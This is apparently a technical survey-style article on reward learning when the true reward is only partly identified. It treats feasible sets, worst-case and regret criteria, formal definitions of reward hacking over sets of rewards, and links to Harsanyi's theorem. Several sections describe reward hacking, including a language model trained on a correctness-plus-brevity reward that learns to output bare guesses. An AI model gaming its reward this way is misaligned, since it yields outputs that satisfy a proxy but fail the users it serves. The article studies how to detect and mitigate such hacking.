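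More answers don't help determine the weight on a feature that never varies between the options. If the robot broke no vases on any of these evenings, the weight on vases could be anything. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical overview, states that comparisons identify only the directions of the weight vector that affect differences in reward. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that training on human preferences can produce useful policies, even though the reward is only partially identified and depends on how developers aggregate the answers and which outcomes they compared.

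### The feasible set and Rob-ReL

The wedge is an example of a *feasible set*, the set of all reward functions consistent with the feedback. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) defines it for almost any kind of feedback. Each piece of feedback confines the true reward to some set, and the feasible set is the intersection of these sets. For example, if we know an expert is optimal, the true reward must be one under which no policy beats the expert's. If we know only that the expert is within t of optimal, more rewards are possible.

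Most existing methods pick an arbitrary member of the feasible set and proceed as if it were the true reward. Lazzati and Metelli object that the result may be very bad under the actual true reward, and that these methods give no estimate of how bad. They start instead from what somebody wants to do with the reward. An application consists of a set of possible outputs x and a loss L(r, x), the cost of choosing x if r is the true reward. If the application is to find a good policy, for example, the loss is the policy's regret. They recommend the x whose largest loss over the feasible set is smallest. This smallest worst-case loss, which they call the *uninformativeness* of the feedback for the application, measures the damage due to non-identification:

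I = min over x of max over r in the feasible set of L(r, x)

The same feedback can be very informative for one application and useless for another. If the output is a reward function, the safest choice may lie outside the feasible set, meaning that the data have ruled it out.

The Rob-ReL algorithm deals with one application, estimating how much better one policy is than another. The loss is the error in that estimate.

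1. It estimates the visit counts of the policies from recorded runs, and the dynamics of any environment in which an expert gave demonstrations from further exploration.
2. It searches the feasible set for the reward that makes the difference in return between the two policies as small as possible, and for the one that makes it as large as possible. Call these two differences m and M. Both searches are convex problems, for which standard methods find the optimum.
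3. It outputs the midpoint, (M + m)/2, and the worst-case error, (M − m)/2.

Lazzati and Metelli prove that, with high probability, the error of the output is at most I plus a chosen tolerance ε, and the reported worst-case error is within ε of I. The number of samples and steps needed grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. The proof assumes that at least one reward function satisfies every constraint by some margin.

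The demonstration uses a simulated three-lane road, where a driver, Alice, passes balls, squares and triangles that she values at 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. It compares a policy that always steers right with one that always steers left. Under Alice's values, steering right is better by 0.39. From six pieces of feedback, Rob-ReL finds m = −0.62 and M = 1.02, so it outputs 0.2 with a worst-case error of 0.82. An arbitrary member of the set could have been wrong by 1.64. The actual error is 0.19, but nobody could know this from the feedback. Since the interval contains zero, the feedback doesn't determine which policy Alice prefers.

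The figure of 0.82 also depends on the paper's convention that every reward lies between 0 and 1. If a reward function fits an expert's optimal behaviour, the same function multiplied by a thousand fits it too, but makes every difference in return a thousand times larger. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) shows that the worst-case regret is infinite for every policy unless rewards are bounded, and acknowledges that nobody knows what bias a particular bound introduces.

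### A written reward as evidence

Where a designer has written a reward by hand, the proxy itself can be a source of information. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, start from the observation that a designer has particular situations in mind and checks that the reward works there. They assume that she is more likely to write a proxy the better the behaviour it produces *in the training environment*, as judged by the true reward. Behaviour has features, such as the number of steps on grass, and the true reward is a weighted sum of them with weights w. If φ̃ stands for the average features of the behaviour that a proxy produces in training, then

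P(proxy | w) ∝ exp(β w · φ̃)

where a larger β means a more competent designer. Bayes' rule then turns a prior distribution over w into a posterior distribution, so this method yields a probability for each candidate and not only a set. The exact calculation must sum over every proxy that the designer could have written, and solve a planning problem for each. One approximation samples a few alternatives. The other pretends that the designer gave β demonstrations of the behaviour that her proxy produces.

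The test environment, Lavaland, is a grid where a robot has to reach a target. The training map is 70% dirt and 30% grass, but 5% of the test map is lava, which the designer forgot. No behaviour in training touches lava, so the weight on lava drops out of the formula above, and the posterior for that weight is the same as the prior. The robot samples weights from the posterior and plans a path that does well under the worst of them. Some samples give lava a very negative reward, so the robot goes around it.

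Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot using their method entered lava less often than one that optimised the proxy literally. This held both when the robot could recognise lava as a separate category and when it saw only 50 raw numbers for each square. It also held when two sensors agreed in training but disagreed about lava in testing, which is a simple model of reward hacking. All methods did much worse when a classifier first sorted each square into dirt, grass or target, because it was quite likely to label some of the lava as target.

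These results come from small grids and simulated designers. Worst-case planning would also make the robot avoid a pot of gold that it had never seen before. Its choices depend on which outcome counts as zero. If one of two actions scores zero under every sampled weight, the robot takes it unless the other action is better under all of them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three ways of setting the zero point, and using average behaviour in training worked best. The prior matters too, particularly for features, such as lava, that the proxy gives no information about. *Generalizing Behavior* shows that even a uniform prior, which gives every reward between −1 and 1 equal weight, makes some policies more likely than others to be the expert's before any data arrive.

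### The assumption that fixes the set

Each of these methods needs a rule that links rewards to data. In Inverse Reward Design, the robot must already know which proxies the designer could have chosen and how a robot would behave under each, according to the follow-up *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018). Changing the rule changes the set of plausible rewards. Suppose a program in the two-state environment always switches states. If we assume the program is optimal, we can rule out reward B, because B rewards staying put. If we assume instead that it may fall short of the optimum by as much as 4, B fits, even though always switching is the worst policy under B. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) builds a feasible set from several imperfect demonstrators, and then needs extra constraints to shrink it, such as requiring the reward to separate better demonstrators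 from worse ones.

Skalse and Abate prove that a slightly wrong rule can give a badly wrong set of rewards. Suppose the learner believes that the expert's discount factor is 0.95 when it is really 0.94. Under the learner's model, adding potential shaping with 0.95 to a reward doesn't change the expert's behaviour, however large Φ is. Under 0.94, the shaping terms no longer cancel. They leave 0.01 × Φ of the next state, which can outweigh the original reward if Φ is large enough. For the standard models of behaviour, no guarantee can then keep the learned reward within 60 degrees of the true one, and the same holds for any error in the assumed dynamics. A wrong value for the expert's noise level, however, doesn't change the ranking of policies. These are worst cases over all reward functions, and Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the candidates might avoid them, provided that the true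 reward is still among the candidates.

Learning the rule from the same data doesn't solve the problem either. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that degenerate solutions always exist for a learner that looks for the simplest combination of reward and behavioural rule. They also cite work by Freedman and colleagues on learners that are wrong about which options a person was choosing between, an error that can be catastrophic.

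The two comparisons about rooms and quiet hours also rest on such an assumption, that one person made both. Suppose instead that someone with weights (3, 1) gave the first answer and someone with weights (1, 3) gave the second. Both answered truthfully, but the wedge contains neither person's weights. If each had answered both questions, their answers would contradict each other, and only the trivial reward with weights (0, 0) would be consistent with all four.

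## What can "hackable" mean when there are many possible true rewards?

Definition 1 of Skalse and colleagues compares two reward functions. If we replace the single true reward with a set of plausible rewards, the definition must also specify for which of those rewards the return has to fall. No published work appears to settle this in general. The four definitions below, and the relations between them, come from adding this clause to Definition 1.

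Let P be the proxy, T the plausible set and Π the set of available policies. A switch from π to π′ is a *hack under R* if

J_P(π) < J_P(π′) and J_R(π) > J_R(π′).

| The proxy is | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| possibly hackable | ∃R∈T ∃π,π′∈Π: the switch is a hack under R | Some switch is a hack under at least one member |
| hackable for every member | ∀R∈T ∃π,π′∈Π: the switch is a hack under R | Under each member some switch is a hack, perhaps a different one each time |
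| unanimously hackable | ∃π,π′∈Π ∀R∈T: the switch is a hack under R | One switch is a hack under all members |
| hackable in expectation | ∃π,π′∈Π: J_P(π) < J_P(π′) and E[J_R(π)] > E[J_R(π′)] | Some switch raises the proxy return and lowers the average return |

The average in the last row requires a weight for each member of T. The average return equals the return under the average reward, so this row is the original definition applied to the proxy and the average reward.

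The second and third rows contain the same symbols in a different order, which changes the meaning. For example, every guest at a dinner may dislike some dish even if there is no dish they all dislike.

### A different hack under each reward

Suppose the owner of the cleaning robot values one room at 3 and the other two at 1. The developers know that her favourite is either the attic or the bedroom, but not which. The plausible set then contains two rewards, an attic reward [3, 1, 1] and a bedroom reward [1, 3, 1]. The proxy is again the room count, [1, 1, 1], and the robot has the same eight deterministic policies.

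Twenty-two switches raise the room count. Of these, only the switch from the attic alone to the bedroom and kitchen gives up the attic, so it is the only one that lowers the return under the attic reward. By the same reasoning, only one switch is a hack under the bedroom reward.

| Switch | Proxy return | Under the attic reward | Under the bedroom reward | Under their mean, [2, 2, 1] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
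| Attic → bedroom and kitchen | 1 → 2 | 3 → 2 | 1 → 4 | 2 → 3 |
| Bedroom → attic and kitchen | 1 → 2 | 1 → 4 | 3 → 2 | 2 → 3 |

The proxy is therefore hackable for every member but not unanimously hackable. With equal weights it isn't hackable in expectation either, since no room in the mean reward is worth more than the other two together. (It becomes hackable in expectation once one of the two rewards has a weight above 3/4.)

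The difference matters for supervising the robot. Because the proxy is hackable for every member, the developers know before training that some switch would raise the room count and leave the owner worse off, but they can't tell which one. If the proxy were unanimously hackable, they could identify the switch and forbid it without learning which room she prefers.

This example depends on the robot not randomising. Suppose it cleaned the attic with probability one third and the bedroom with probability one third, then switched to always cleaning the kitchen. The proxy return would rise from 2/3 to 1, while the return under each of the attic and bedroom rewards would fall from 4/3 to 1, so the switch would be a unanimous hack.

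### Which definition implies which

A unanimous hack is a hack under each member, so a unanimously hackable proxy is hackable for every member, and a proxy that is hackable for every member is possibly hackable. A unanimous hack also lowers any weighted average of the returns, so the proxy is hackable in expectation whatever the weights. An average can fall only if at least one of its returns falls, so hackability in expectation implies possible hackability.

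Hackability for every member and hackability in expectation do not imply each other. In the house with the attic and bedroom rewards, the proxy is hackable for every member but not in expectation. The reverse happens with the same proxy, [1, 1, 1], when the plausible true rewards are [1, 1, 1] and [1, 1, 5]. The proxy can't be hackable against the first, which is identical to it, but it is hackable against the mean, [1, 1, 3]. Switching from the kitchen to the attic and bedroom raises the proxy return from 1 to 2 and lowers the average return from 3 to 2.

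Developers mostly care about the verdict that a proxy is not hackable, because they want to know that it is safe to optimise. If a proxy is not even possibly hackable, raising its return cannot lower the return under any member of T, whether T holds guesses about what one person wants or the wishes of several people. If a proxy is merely not unanimously hackable, each switch that raises its return leaves the return under at least one member no lower, but that member may differ from switch to switch, and the true reward need not be among the members spared.

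Adding a member to T can make a proxy count as possibly hackable, and can stop it from counting as hackable for every member or as unanimously hackable, but never the reverse. So under the last two definitions, a proxy may look safer simply because the developers know less.

Both definitions fail whenever a reward-learning method optimises an arbitrary member of the feasible set, as most do. The proxy is then itself a member of T and can't be hackable against itself, so it is neither unanimously hackable nor hackable for every member, however badly it might serve the owner. A learned reward that fits its own data can count as hackable only under possible hackability or hackability in expectation.

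### Choosing a policy without knowing the reward

The definitions classify a proxy, but choosing a policy also requires a decision rule. Two rules follow directly from the definitions. The first rejects any switch that lowers the return under at least one member. The second rejects a switch only if it lowers the return under every member, so it forbids only unanimous hacks. Hackability for every member has no matching rule because it doesn't single out any switch.

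Forbidding unanimous hacks is close to a principle on which Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, reports a consensus among decision theorists. One option weakly dominates another if it is at least as good in every possible state of the world and better in some, and nobody should choose the dominated option. After a unanimous hack the robot follows a policy that its old policy dominates. Manski adds that the hard part is choosing among options that nothing dominates, and describes three widely used criteria. Applied to rewards, they are:

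- **Average return:** choose the policy π with the highest E[J_R(π)].
- **Worst-case return:** choose the policy with the highest value of min over R in T of J_R(π).
- **Worst-case regret:** choose the policy with the lowest value of max over R in T of [J_R* − J_R(π)], where J_R* is the best return that any policy achieves under R.

Each criterion gives every policy a single score, so each defines its own notion of hacking, in which the proxy return rises and the score gets worse. A unanimous hack worsens all three scores, at least when T is finite. If any score gets worse, the return has fallen under some member of T. So these notions all lie between unanimous and possible hackability.

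The plausible rewards still differ. Suppose the robot has time for one room each evening, and the plausible set consists of a kitchen-first reward, [0, 1, 3], and an attic-first reward, [12, 10, 3].

| Room cleaned | Kitchen-first return | Attic-first return | Average return | Worst-case return | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attic | 0 | 12 | **6** | 0 | 3 |
| Bedroom | 1 | 10 | 5.5 | 1 | **2** |
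| Kitchen | 3 | 3 | 3 | **3** | 9 |

The robot cleans a different room under each criterion. The rule that allows no loss under any possible true reward keeps the robot in whichever room it already cleans, because every switch lowers one of the two returns. Letting the robot randomise between rooms does not change these results.

Suppose training on the proxy [1, 2, 3] moves the robot from the attic to the bedroom and then to the kitchen. The move to the bedroom is a hack by average return but an improvement by both worst-case criteria. The move to the kitchen is an improvement by worst-case return but a hack by average return and by worst-case regret, which rises from 2 to 9.

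These criteria also depend on the units of each reward, which the first three definitions do not. Whether a switch is a hack under R depends only on how R ranks the policies, so R's units don't matter. Dividing the attic-first reward by four doesn't change its ranking, but average return now selects the kitchen and worst-case return selects the bedroom. If T contains the wishes of two people, choosing the units means deciding how much one person's gain counts against the other's.

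Worst-case return has a further weakness, which is that adding a constant to one candidate reward can change which policy it selects. Adding 3 to every room in the original kitchen-first reward changes no preference between rooms, yet it moves the worst-case choice from the kitchen to the bedroom. Average return and worst-case regret select the same rooms as before, because their choices depend only on differences in return between policies. Comparisons of complete runs can't reveal such a constant, so the worst-case choice can depend on a number that this data can't determine. The zero-point problem in Inverse Reward Design has the same cause.

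Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, prefer regret for a related reason. Worst-case regret penalises a policy under a reward only if another policy does better under that same reward, whereas worst-case return may penalise it because the reward is low for every policy. Also, if a policy's worst-case regret is δ, no other policy can beat it by more than δ under any reward in the set.

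They compared worst-case regret and worst-case return on 20 randomly generated environments with ten states and five actions. The program started with only an interval for each of the 50 rewards. It could ask whether a given reward was at least b, and each answer halved that reward's interval. After each answer, it recomputed its policy using one of the two criteria and chose its next question. The most successful version used regret and asked about the rewards that most affected either its current policy or the policy that would most outperform it. On average, it reached zero worst-case regret in fewer than 100 questions, although 67.8% of the total width of the intervals remained. Its policies also lost much less under the true reward than those selected using worst-case return.

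A wide range of rewards can remain plausible even when the choice of policy is clear, if one policy is optimal under all of them. The experiment used simulated answers without mistakes, and calculating regret exactly was practical only for small environments.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) also argues against relying on averages, but it considers the worst case over training situations instead of rewards. In its example, the program should go to a piece of cheese, which is usually in the corner. A policy that always goes to the corner has a nearly optimal average return because the cheese is rarely elsewhere. Choosing training situations for high regret makes these rare cases more common.

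Worst-case return can also leave too many policies tied. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) studies problems where the reward is known but the transition probabilities could be any in a given set. It gives an example in which every policy has the best possible worst-case return but only one is undominated. The paper therefore adds dominance as a second test.

### Improving on an existing policy

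The rule that allows no loss under any member needs a starting point, which in practice is usually a policy already in use. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, formalise it for uncertain transitions and call the extension to uncertain rewards straightforward. Written for rewards, with π₀ as the reference policy, their rule selects

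the policy π with the highest value of min over R in T of [J_R(π) − J_R(π₀)].

The score of π₀ itself is zero, so the chosen policy never does worse than π₀ under any member.

The same R applies to both returns in the brackets. Petrik and colleagues contrast this with a standard test, which accepts a new policy only if its lowest possible return is at least the highest possible return of the old one. In the house with the attic and bedroom rewards, a robot that cleans only the attic gets a return of 3 or 1. If it also cleans the kitchen, it gets 4 or 2, a gain of 1 whichever reward is true. The standard test rejects the change because 2 is less than 3. It would even reject the existing policy as a replacement for itself, because 1 is less than 3.

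Randomising between actions can also help. In an example from Petrik and colleagues, one action improves on the old policy by 1 in one scenario and by nothing in the other, and a second action does the reverse. Neither action guarantees a gain, but choosing between them with equal probability guarantees an expected gain of one half. Petrik and colleagues prove that finding the best such policy is NP-hard when the transitions are uncertain, so an efficient general algorithm is unlikely to exist. The problem is easier when only the rewards are uncertain, because each policy's visit counts are then fixed and its return is linear in them. With finitely many plausible rewards, it is an ordinary linear programme.

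The drawback of this rule is that it may permit no change at all, as in the one-room evenings. The more the rewards in the set conflict, the more often the robot keeps its current behavior, which is acceptable only if the reference policy is acceptable.

### When the same run is both a hack and a success

All four definitions are about what could happen somewhere in a policy set, but after training, people often want to know whether a particular run went wrong. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) defines a single update as a hack if it raises the return under the training reward and lowers it under the intended reward. With only one switch, "for every member" and "unanimously" mean the same thing, as they do for the two-policy sets in the guarantee by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues. The remaining task is to find the members under which the return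 fell.

*Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) analyses a case where the proxy's hackability depends on which possible true reward is considered. Developers of language models often add up several rewards, such as a *primary* reward for correct answers and an *auxiliary* reward for short ones, and use the sum as the proxy. The paper assumes the true reward is some combination of the same two rewards, but the training process has no access to that combination.

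The model has one prompt and three actions. One action earns nothing, and the other two are like a short guess and a worked solution. The *compatibility* η is the probability that one answer earns both rewards. The *primary success rate* ρ is the probability that a worked solution is correct when it doesn't earn both rewards.

| Action | Probability of the primary reward | Probability of the auxiliary reward |
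|---|---|---|
| Short guess | η | 1 |
| Worked solution | η + (1 − η)ρ | η |

If each reward is worth 1 and the proxy is their sum, the guess's expected proxy reward exceeds the worked solution's by (1 − η)(1 − ρ). This is positive whenever η and ρ are both below 1, because being short is easier than being right. Li and colleagues prove a corresponding result about training for any proxy that treats the two rewards alike and increases when an answer earns one of them instead of none. With such a proxy, an idealised, noise-free version of GRPO (a method that scores each answer relative to other answers to the same prompt) converges to the guess from any starting point.

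Whether this is reward hacking depends on the true reward. Li and colleagues require that some other policy has a lower proxy return than the proxy's optimum and a higher true return. Let the true reward be w_P times the primary reward plus w_A times the auxiliary reward, with w_P larger than w_A. The worked solution then beats the guess by

(1 − η)(ρ · w_P − w_A),

so hacking occurs exactly when the primary success rate times the primary weight exceeds the auxiliary weight. If only correctness counts, any positive success rate is enough.

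Li and colleagues illustrate the model with ρ = 0.9 and η = 0.1. The first row below is their example, and the second applies their condition to a true reward that values brevity almost as much as correctness.

| True weights (correct / short) | Return of the guess | Return of the worked solution | ρ · w_P against w_A | Hacking? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.83 | 0.81 > 0.1 | Yes |
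| 0.52 / 0.48 | 0.532 | 0.521 | 0.468 < 0.48 | No |

The proxy, the training and the final behaviour are the same in both rows. If the weights add up to 1, the classification changes at a weight of about 0.526 on correctness, so two people who give correctness weights of 0.52 and 0.53 would disagree about whether the run was a hack.

If both rows belong to the plausible set, moving from worked solutions to guesses loses 0.64 under one reward and gains 0.01 under the other. The move therefore isn't a unanimous hack, but all three single-score criteria count it as a hack when the average uses equal weights. Counting how many rewards rise and how many fall would hide this difference in size.

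The 0.52/0.48 reward and the proxy still form a hackable pair in the sense of Skalse and colleagues. If the program chooses the guess 92.5% of the time and the useless action otherwise, its proxy return is higher than the worked solution's (1.0175 against 1.01), but its true return is lower (0.492 against 0.521). Even so, fully optimising the proxy produces the best policy under the true reward, as with rewards A and C in the two-state environment.

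Li and colleagues tested the effect on language models. In the main mathematics experiment, the primary reward was 1 for a correct final answer and the auxiliary reward was 1 for an answer under 200 tokens (the word fragments a model processes). They measured pass@4, the share of held-out problems for which at least one of four answers is correct. These are the results for Qwen3-4B, a model with about 4 billion parameters.

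| Training reward | pass@4 | Mean length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.076 | 497 |
| Correctness only | 0.634 | 310 |
| Correctness plus brevity | 0.220 | 9 |
| Brevity counts only if the answer is correct | 0.581 | 175 |

The model trained on the summed reward learned to print a bare guess. Its pass@4 was nearly three times the base model's, but about a third of what training on correctness alone achieved. The run therefore improved correctness on this measure, and it looks like a hack only when compared with a policy the same model could have learned.

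The last row shows *trust-anchored gating*, the remedy that Li and colleagues propose. In their experiments, a short wrong answer earns 0, a long correct one ½ and a short correct one 1. Reducing the weight on brevity was less reliable. With a weight of 0.9 on correctness and 0.1 on brevity, the same model still ended at a pass@4 of 0.213. This is because GRPO rescales the rewards within each group of answers. When no answer in a group is correct, the small bonus for brevity is the only difference between them, and rescaling turns it into a full-strength signal.

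Gating requires somebody to decide which reward comes first. Li and colleagues train the model briefly on each reward alone and choose the one that changes its behaviour least, because they expect easily exploited rewards to cause large shifts. This method picked correctness in every setting they tried. A small shift is evidence that a reward is hard to exploit, but they acknowledge that it doesn't guarantee agreement with the unknown true reward. The auxiliary rewards in their experiments were artificial, and some, such as a bonus for negative answers, were flaws that nobody would defend as goals. Li and colleagues leave cases with several primary rewards, or with none that deserves priority, to future work.

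## Does the impossibility theorem survive when the true reward is a set?

The theorem survives in a stronger form under one of the definitions. Under the other two it weakens, by an amount that depends on which rewards are in the set. These results appear to be unpublished, but they have short derivations from Theorem 1 of Skalse and colleagues and a textbook fact about linear inequalities.

These results all use the full policy set. Here p is the stripped vector of the proxy, r₁, …, r_m are the stripped vectors of the plausible set's members, and d is a change in visit counts. As in the geometric proof of Theorem 1, d can point in any direction, and only the signs of p · d and r_i · d matter. The results also hold, as Theorem 1 does, for the near-optimal policies and the nearly deterministic ones.

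### If no member may lose

Suppose the plausible set contains two non-trivial rewards that are not equivalent. By Theorem 1, a non-trivial proxy is unhackable against a non-trivial reward only if it is equivalent to that reward. No proxy can be equivalent to both rewards, because they would then be equivalent to each other. So every non-trivial proxy is possibly hackable, including the set's members and any average of them.

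Suppose a change d raises the return under the first member of the set and lowers it under the second. The proxy must not reward d, because d lowers the second member's return. It must not penalise d either, because the reverse change would then raise the proxy return while lowering the first member's return. The proxy return must therefore stay the same under every such change. On the full policy set these changes fill an open range of directions, and a linear function that is zero on an open range of directions is zero everywhere.

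On a finite policy set, a useful proxy may still exist despite the contested changes. The two people with values [1, 2, 3] and [3, 2, 1] disagree about every choice between two single rooms, so a safe proxy must value all three rooms equally. Over the robot's eight deterministic policies, the room count and its multiples are therefore the only non-trivial proxies that are safe for both people.

Under the original theorem, designers could still aim for the direction of the true reward. If the set contains two non-equivalent rewards, there is no such target. More data helps only if it narrows the set to rewards that are all equivalent. Unlimited noisy comparisons of complete runs do this, but observations of an optimal policy do not.

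Theorem 1 is still open to the usual objection that it counts reversals of any size. If the plausible set consists of rewards A and C from the two-state environment, every non-trivial proxy fails, yet "always switch" is the best policy under both rewards. A failed proxy also doesn't mislead at every step. For a proxy inside the wedge of weights on clean rooms and quiet hours, if all directions of change are equally likely, about 80% of the changes that raise the proxy return also raise the return under every reward in the wedge. A developer could keep the proxy and reject the other 20%, as the rule of no loss relative to a reference policy does.

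### If each member needs its own hack

By Theorem 1, a non-trivial proxy avoids being hackable for every member of the set exactly when it is equivalent to at least one of them. With a single true reward, there is only one safe non-trivial proxy, up to equivalence. With a set, there is one for each class of equivalent members.

With a finite set this matters little, because a randomly drawn proxy still has probability zero of landing on one of the safe directions (when there are at least two dimensions). With an infinite set, that probability can be positive. The wedge covers a tenth of all directions, and every proxy in it is safe in this sense, so it is no longer true that almost every proxy is hackable.

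No change of policy lowers the return under a trivial reward, so if the plausible set contains even one, no proxy can be hackable for every member or unanimously hackable. Trivial rewards are easily included, because the inequalities that define the wedge also admit the weights (0, 0), and any expert behaviour is optimal under a reward of zero everywhere. Anyone who uses either definition has to remove trivial rewards from the set first.

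### If one change must hurt everyone

A unanimous hack is a single d with p · d > 0 and r_i · d < 0 for every i. No such d exists if p is a weighted sum of the members, p = c₁r₁ + … + c_m r_m, with no negative weights. If d lowers the return under every member, then p · d is a sum of terms that are zero or negative, so the proxy return can't rise.

For a finite plausible set, Gordan's theorem of the alternative shows that almost nothing else rules it out. The theorem concerns a finite list of vectors, and exactly one of two things is true of any such list. Either some d has a positive inner product with every vector on it, or the vectors can be multiplied by non-negative numbers, at least one of them positive, so that they add up to zero. Put p, −r₁, …, −r_m on the list. The first alternative is then a unanimous hack. The second says that

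y₀p = y₁r₁ + … + y_m r_m

for some non-negative numbers that are not all zero. If y₀ is positive, dividing by it makes p a non-negative combination of the members. If y₀ is zero, some weighted sum of the members is itself zero. The members then conflict so completely that no change harms them all, and every proxy escapes.

The robot that may randomise is an example of the first case. Its plausible set is again the attic reward [3, 1, 1] and the bedroom reward [1, 3, 1]. At first it always cleans the attic and bedroom and never cleans the kitchen. It then switches to always cleaning the kitchen and cleaning the attic and bedroom two thirds of the time each.

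| Reward | Return of (1, 1, 0) | Return of (⅔, ⅔, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy [1, 1, 1] | 2 | 2.33 |
| Attic reward [3, 1, 1] | 4 | 3.67 |
| Bedroom reward [1, 3, 1] | 4 | 3.67 |
| Proxy [2, 2, 1] | 4 | 3.67 |

The room count rises while both plausible returns fall. The proxy [2, 2, 1] also falls because it is the average of the two. Any combination of the attic and bedroom rewards gives the kitchen a quarter of the combined value of the other two rooms, whereas the room count gives it half.

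The non-negative combinations of a set of vectors form a *cone*. Here the cone is a flat wedge in three-dimensional space, so a proxy drawn at random lies outside it with probability one. If we add a kitchen reward, [1, 1, 3], the cone gains volume, and a proxy avoids unanimous hacks exactly when it gives each room at least a fifth of the total value. The room count does, and so do 16% of all the ways to divide a fixed total between the three rooms. A designer can therefore get the values somewhat wrong and still avoid unanimous hacks, whereas under Theorem 1 any error in the proxy's direction makes it hackable.

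The cone has volume only if the stripped vectors of the members span the whole space, which has |S|(|A| − 1) dimensions. With 1,000 states and ten actions, that takes 9,000 linearly independent members. With fewer, almost every proxy is still unanimously hackable unless the members conflict completely. The requirement drops sharply if a few features determine both the proxy and the true reward, as in the robot example, where three numbers fix every reward. But this helps only if the proxy actually has that form. The robot has eight actions, so its full reward space has seven dimensions. Its proxy could contain a stray bonus of 0.01 for cleaning the attic and bedroom without the kitchen, which those three numbers can't express.

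That bonus is enough for a unanimous hack. Suppose the robot cleans everything or nothing with equal probability, then switches to cleaning only the attic and bedroom with probability 0.499, only the kitchen with probability 0.499, and nothing otherwise. The switch raises its proxy return from 1.5 to about 1.502 and lowers its return under each of the three plausible rewards from 2.5 to 2.495, so the hack that the theorem requires exists but is tiny.

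When a proxy escapes the theorem, the protection covers the whole of training, not only single steps. Each step may lower the return under a different reward in the set, but if the proxy return is higher at the end of training than at the start, the return under at least one of those rewards is no lower. If every reward in the set has a positive weight in the proxy, no other policy dominates the policy that maximises the proxy.

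### Harsanyi's theorem

Economists have known this cone for decades. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, proved a theorem that he used to defend utilitarianism. d'Aspremont and Mongin (2008) restate it in *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*. There is a convex set of social states, for example a set of rules and all lotteries over them. Each individual has a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function, which means that the utility of a lottery is the average utility of its outcomes. So does a "moral observer". If the observer is indifferent between two states whenever every individual is, then the observer's utility W must be a weighted sum of the individual utilities U_i plus a constant:

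W = β₁U₁ + … + β_n U_n + γ

The polytope of visit counts is a convex set, and return is linear on it, so every reward function is a utility function of the kind Harsanyi's theorem uses. If we treat the members of the plausible set as the individuals and the proxy as the observer, the result about unanimous hacks is Harsanyi's theorem with a different condition on the observer, which makes the result less novel but more trustworthy.

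The condition on the observer determines the signs of the weights. Indifference alone allows negative weights. The proxy [1, −1, 0] is half the attic reward minus half the bedroom reward, so it ties whenever both of them tie, but it also rewards the robot for stopping cleaning the bedroom, which lowers both returns. Forbidding unanimous hacks removes the negative weights but allows zeros. The attic reward alone is then an acceptable proxy, although it gives the same return for cleaning only the bedroom as for cleaning only the kitchen, and switching from the first to the second lowers the bedroom return from 3 to 1. d'Aspremont and Mongin get strictly positive weights from the *Strong Pareto* condition, under which the observer must prefer any state that is better for somebody and worse for nobody.

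They also discuss two difficulties with the weights, and both carry over. The first is that the weights may not be unique. Suppose a fourth person, with values [1, 1, 1], joins the three who have a favourite room. The room count equals that person's reward, but it also equals one fifth of the sum of the other three rewards, so we can't tell from the proxy whose wishes it serves. A standard remedy is to require that, for each person, there are two lotteries that only that person has a preference between. Four rewards defined on three rooms can't meet that requirement.

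The other difficulty, raised by Sen, is that the weights depend on how the utilities are written. The proxy [2, 2, 1] gives the attic and bedroom rewards equal weight. If we write the attic reward as [30, 10, 10], which expresses the same preferences, the same proxy gives it a tenth of the bedroom reward's weight. d'Aspremont and Mongin respond by holding each person's preferences fixed and requiring one aggregation rule to cover every utility function that represents them. Under a few further conditions, a single vector of weights must work for all these representations. If we also require that exchanging people's utility levels makes no difference, the weights are equal. They prove that the observer's independence axiom, one of the standard axioms of expected utility, is then equivalent to a condition that makes one person's gains comparable with another's.

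This makes equal weights meaningful, but someone still has to choose a utility function for each person. That choice doesn't affect whether a proxy lies in the cone, and every proxy in the cone passes the unanimity test, but the choice does affect which policy the proxy selects. A probability distribution over the members would also supply weights.

Harsanyi's conclusion also requires the observer's utility function to be linear in lotteries. A reward function meets this condition, but a training method need not optimise a single reward function. A unanimous hack always lowers the worst-case return, so a method that maximises that return directly can't produce one. In general, though, no single reward function ranks policies by their worst-case return.

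### Preferences with gaps

Harsanyi's observer can rank any two states, as the *completeness* axiom requires. An owner whose values are unsettled may violate this axiom. Economists have studied preferences without completeness at least since Aumann's *Utility theory without the completeness axiom* (1962). In *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom* (2004), Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok proved that, under mild conditions on the set of prizes, a possibly incomplete preference over lotteries that satisfies the other standard axioms corresponds to a *set* of utility functions. The person considers one lottery at least as good as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high under every function in the set.

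Suppose the attic and bedroom rewards together represent a single owner in this way. Cleaning only the attic returns 3 and 1, and cleaning only the bedroom returns 1 and 3, so she doesn't rank them. She isn't indifferent either, because then adding a 10% chance of a clean kitchen to the attic option would make her prefer it to the bedroom. That addition only raises the attic's returns to 3.1 and 1.1, so she still doesn't rank them.

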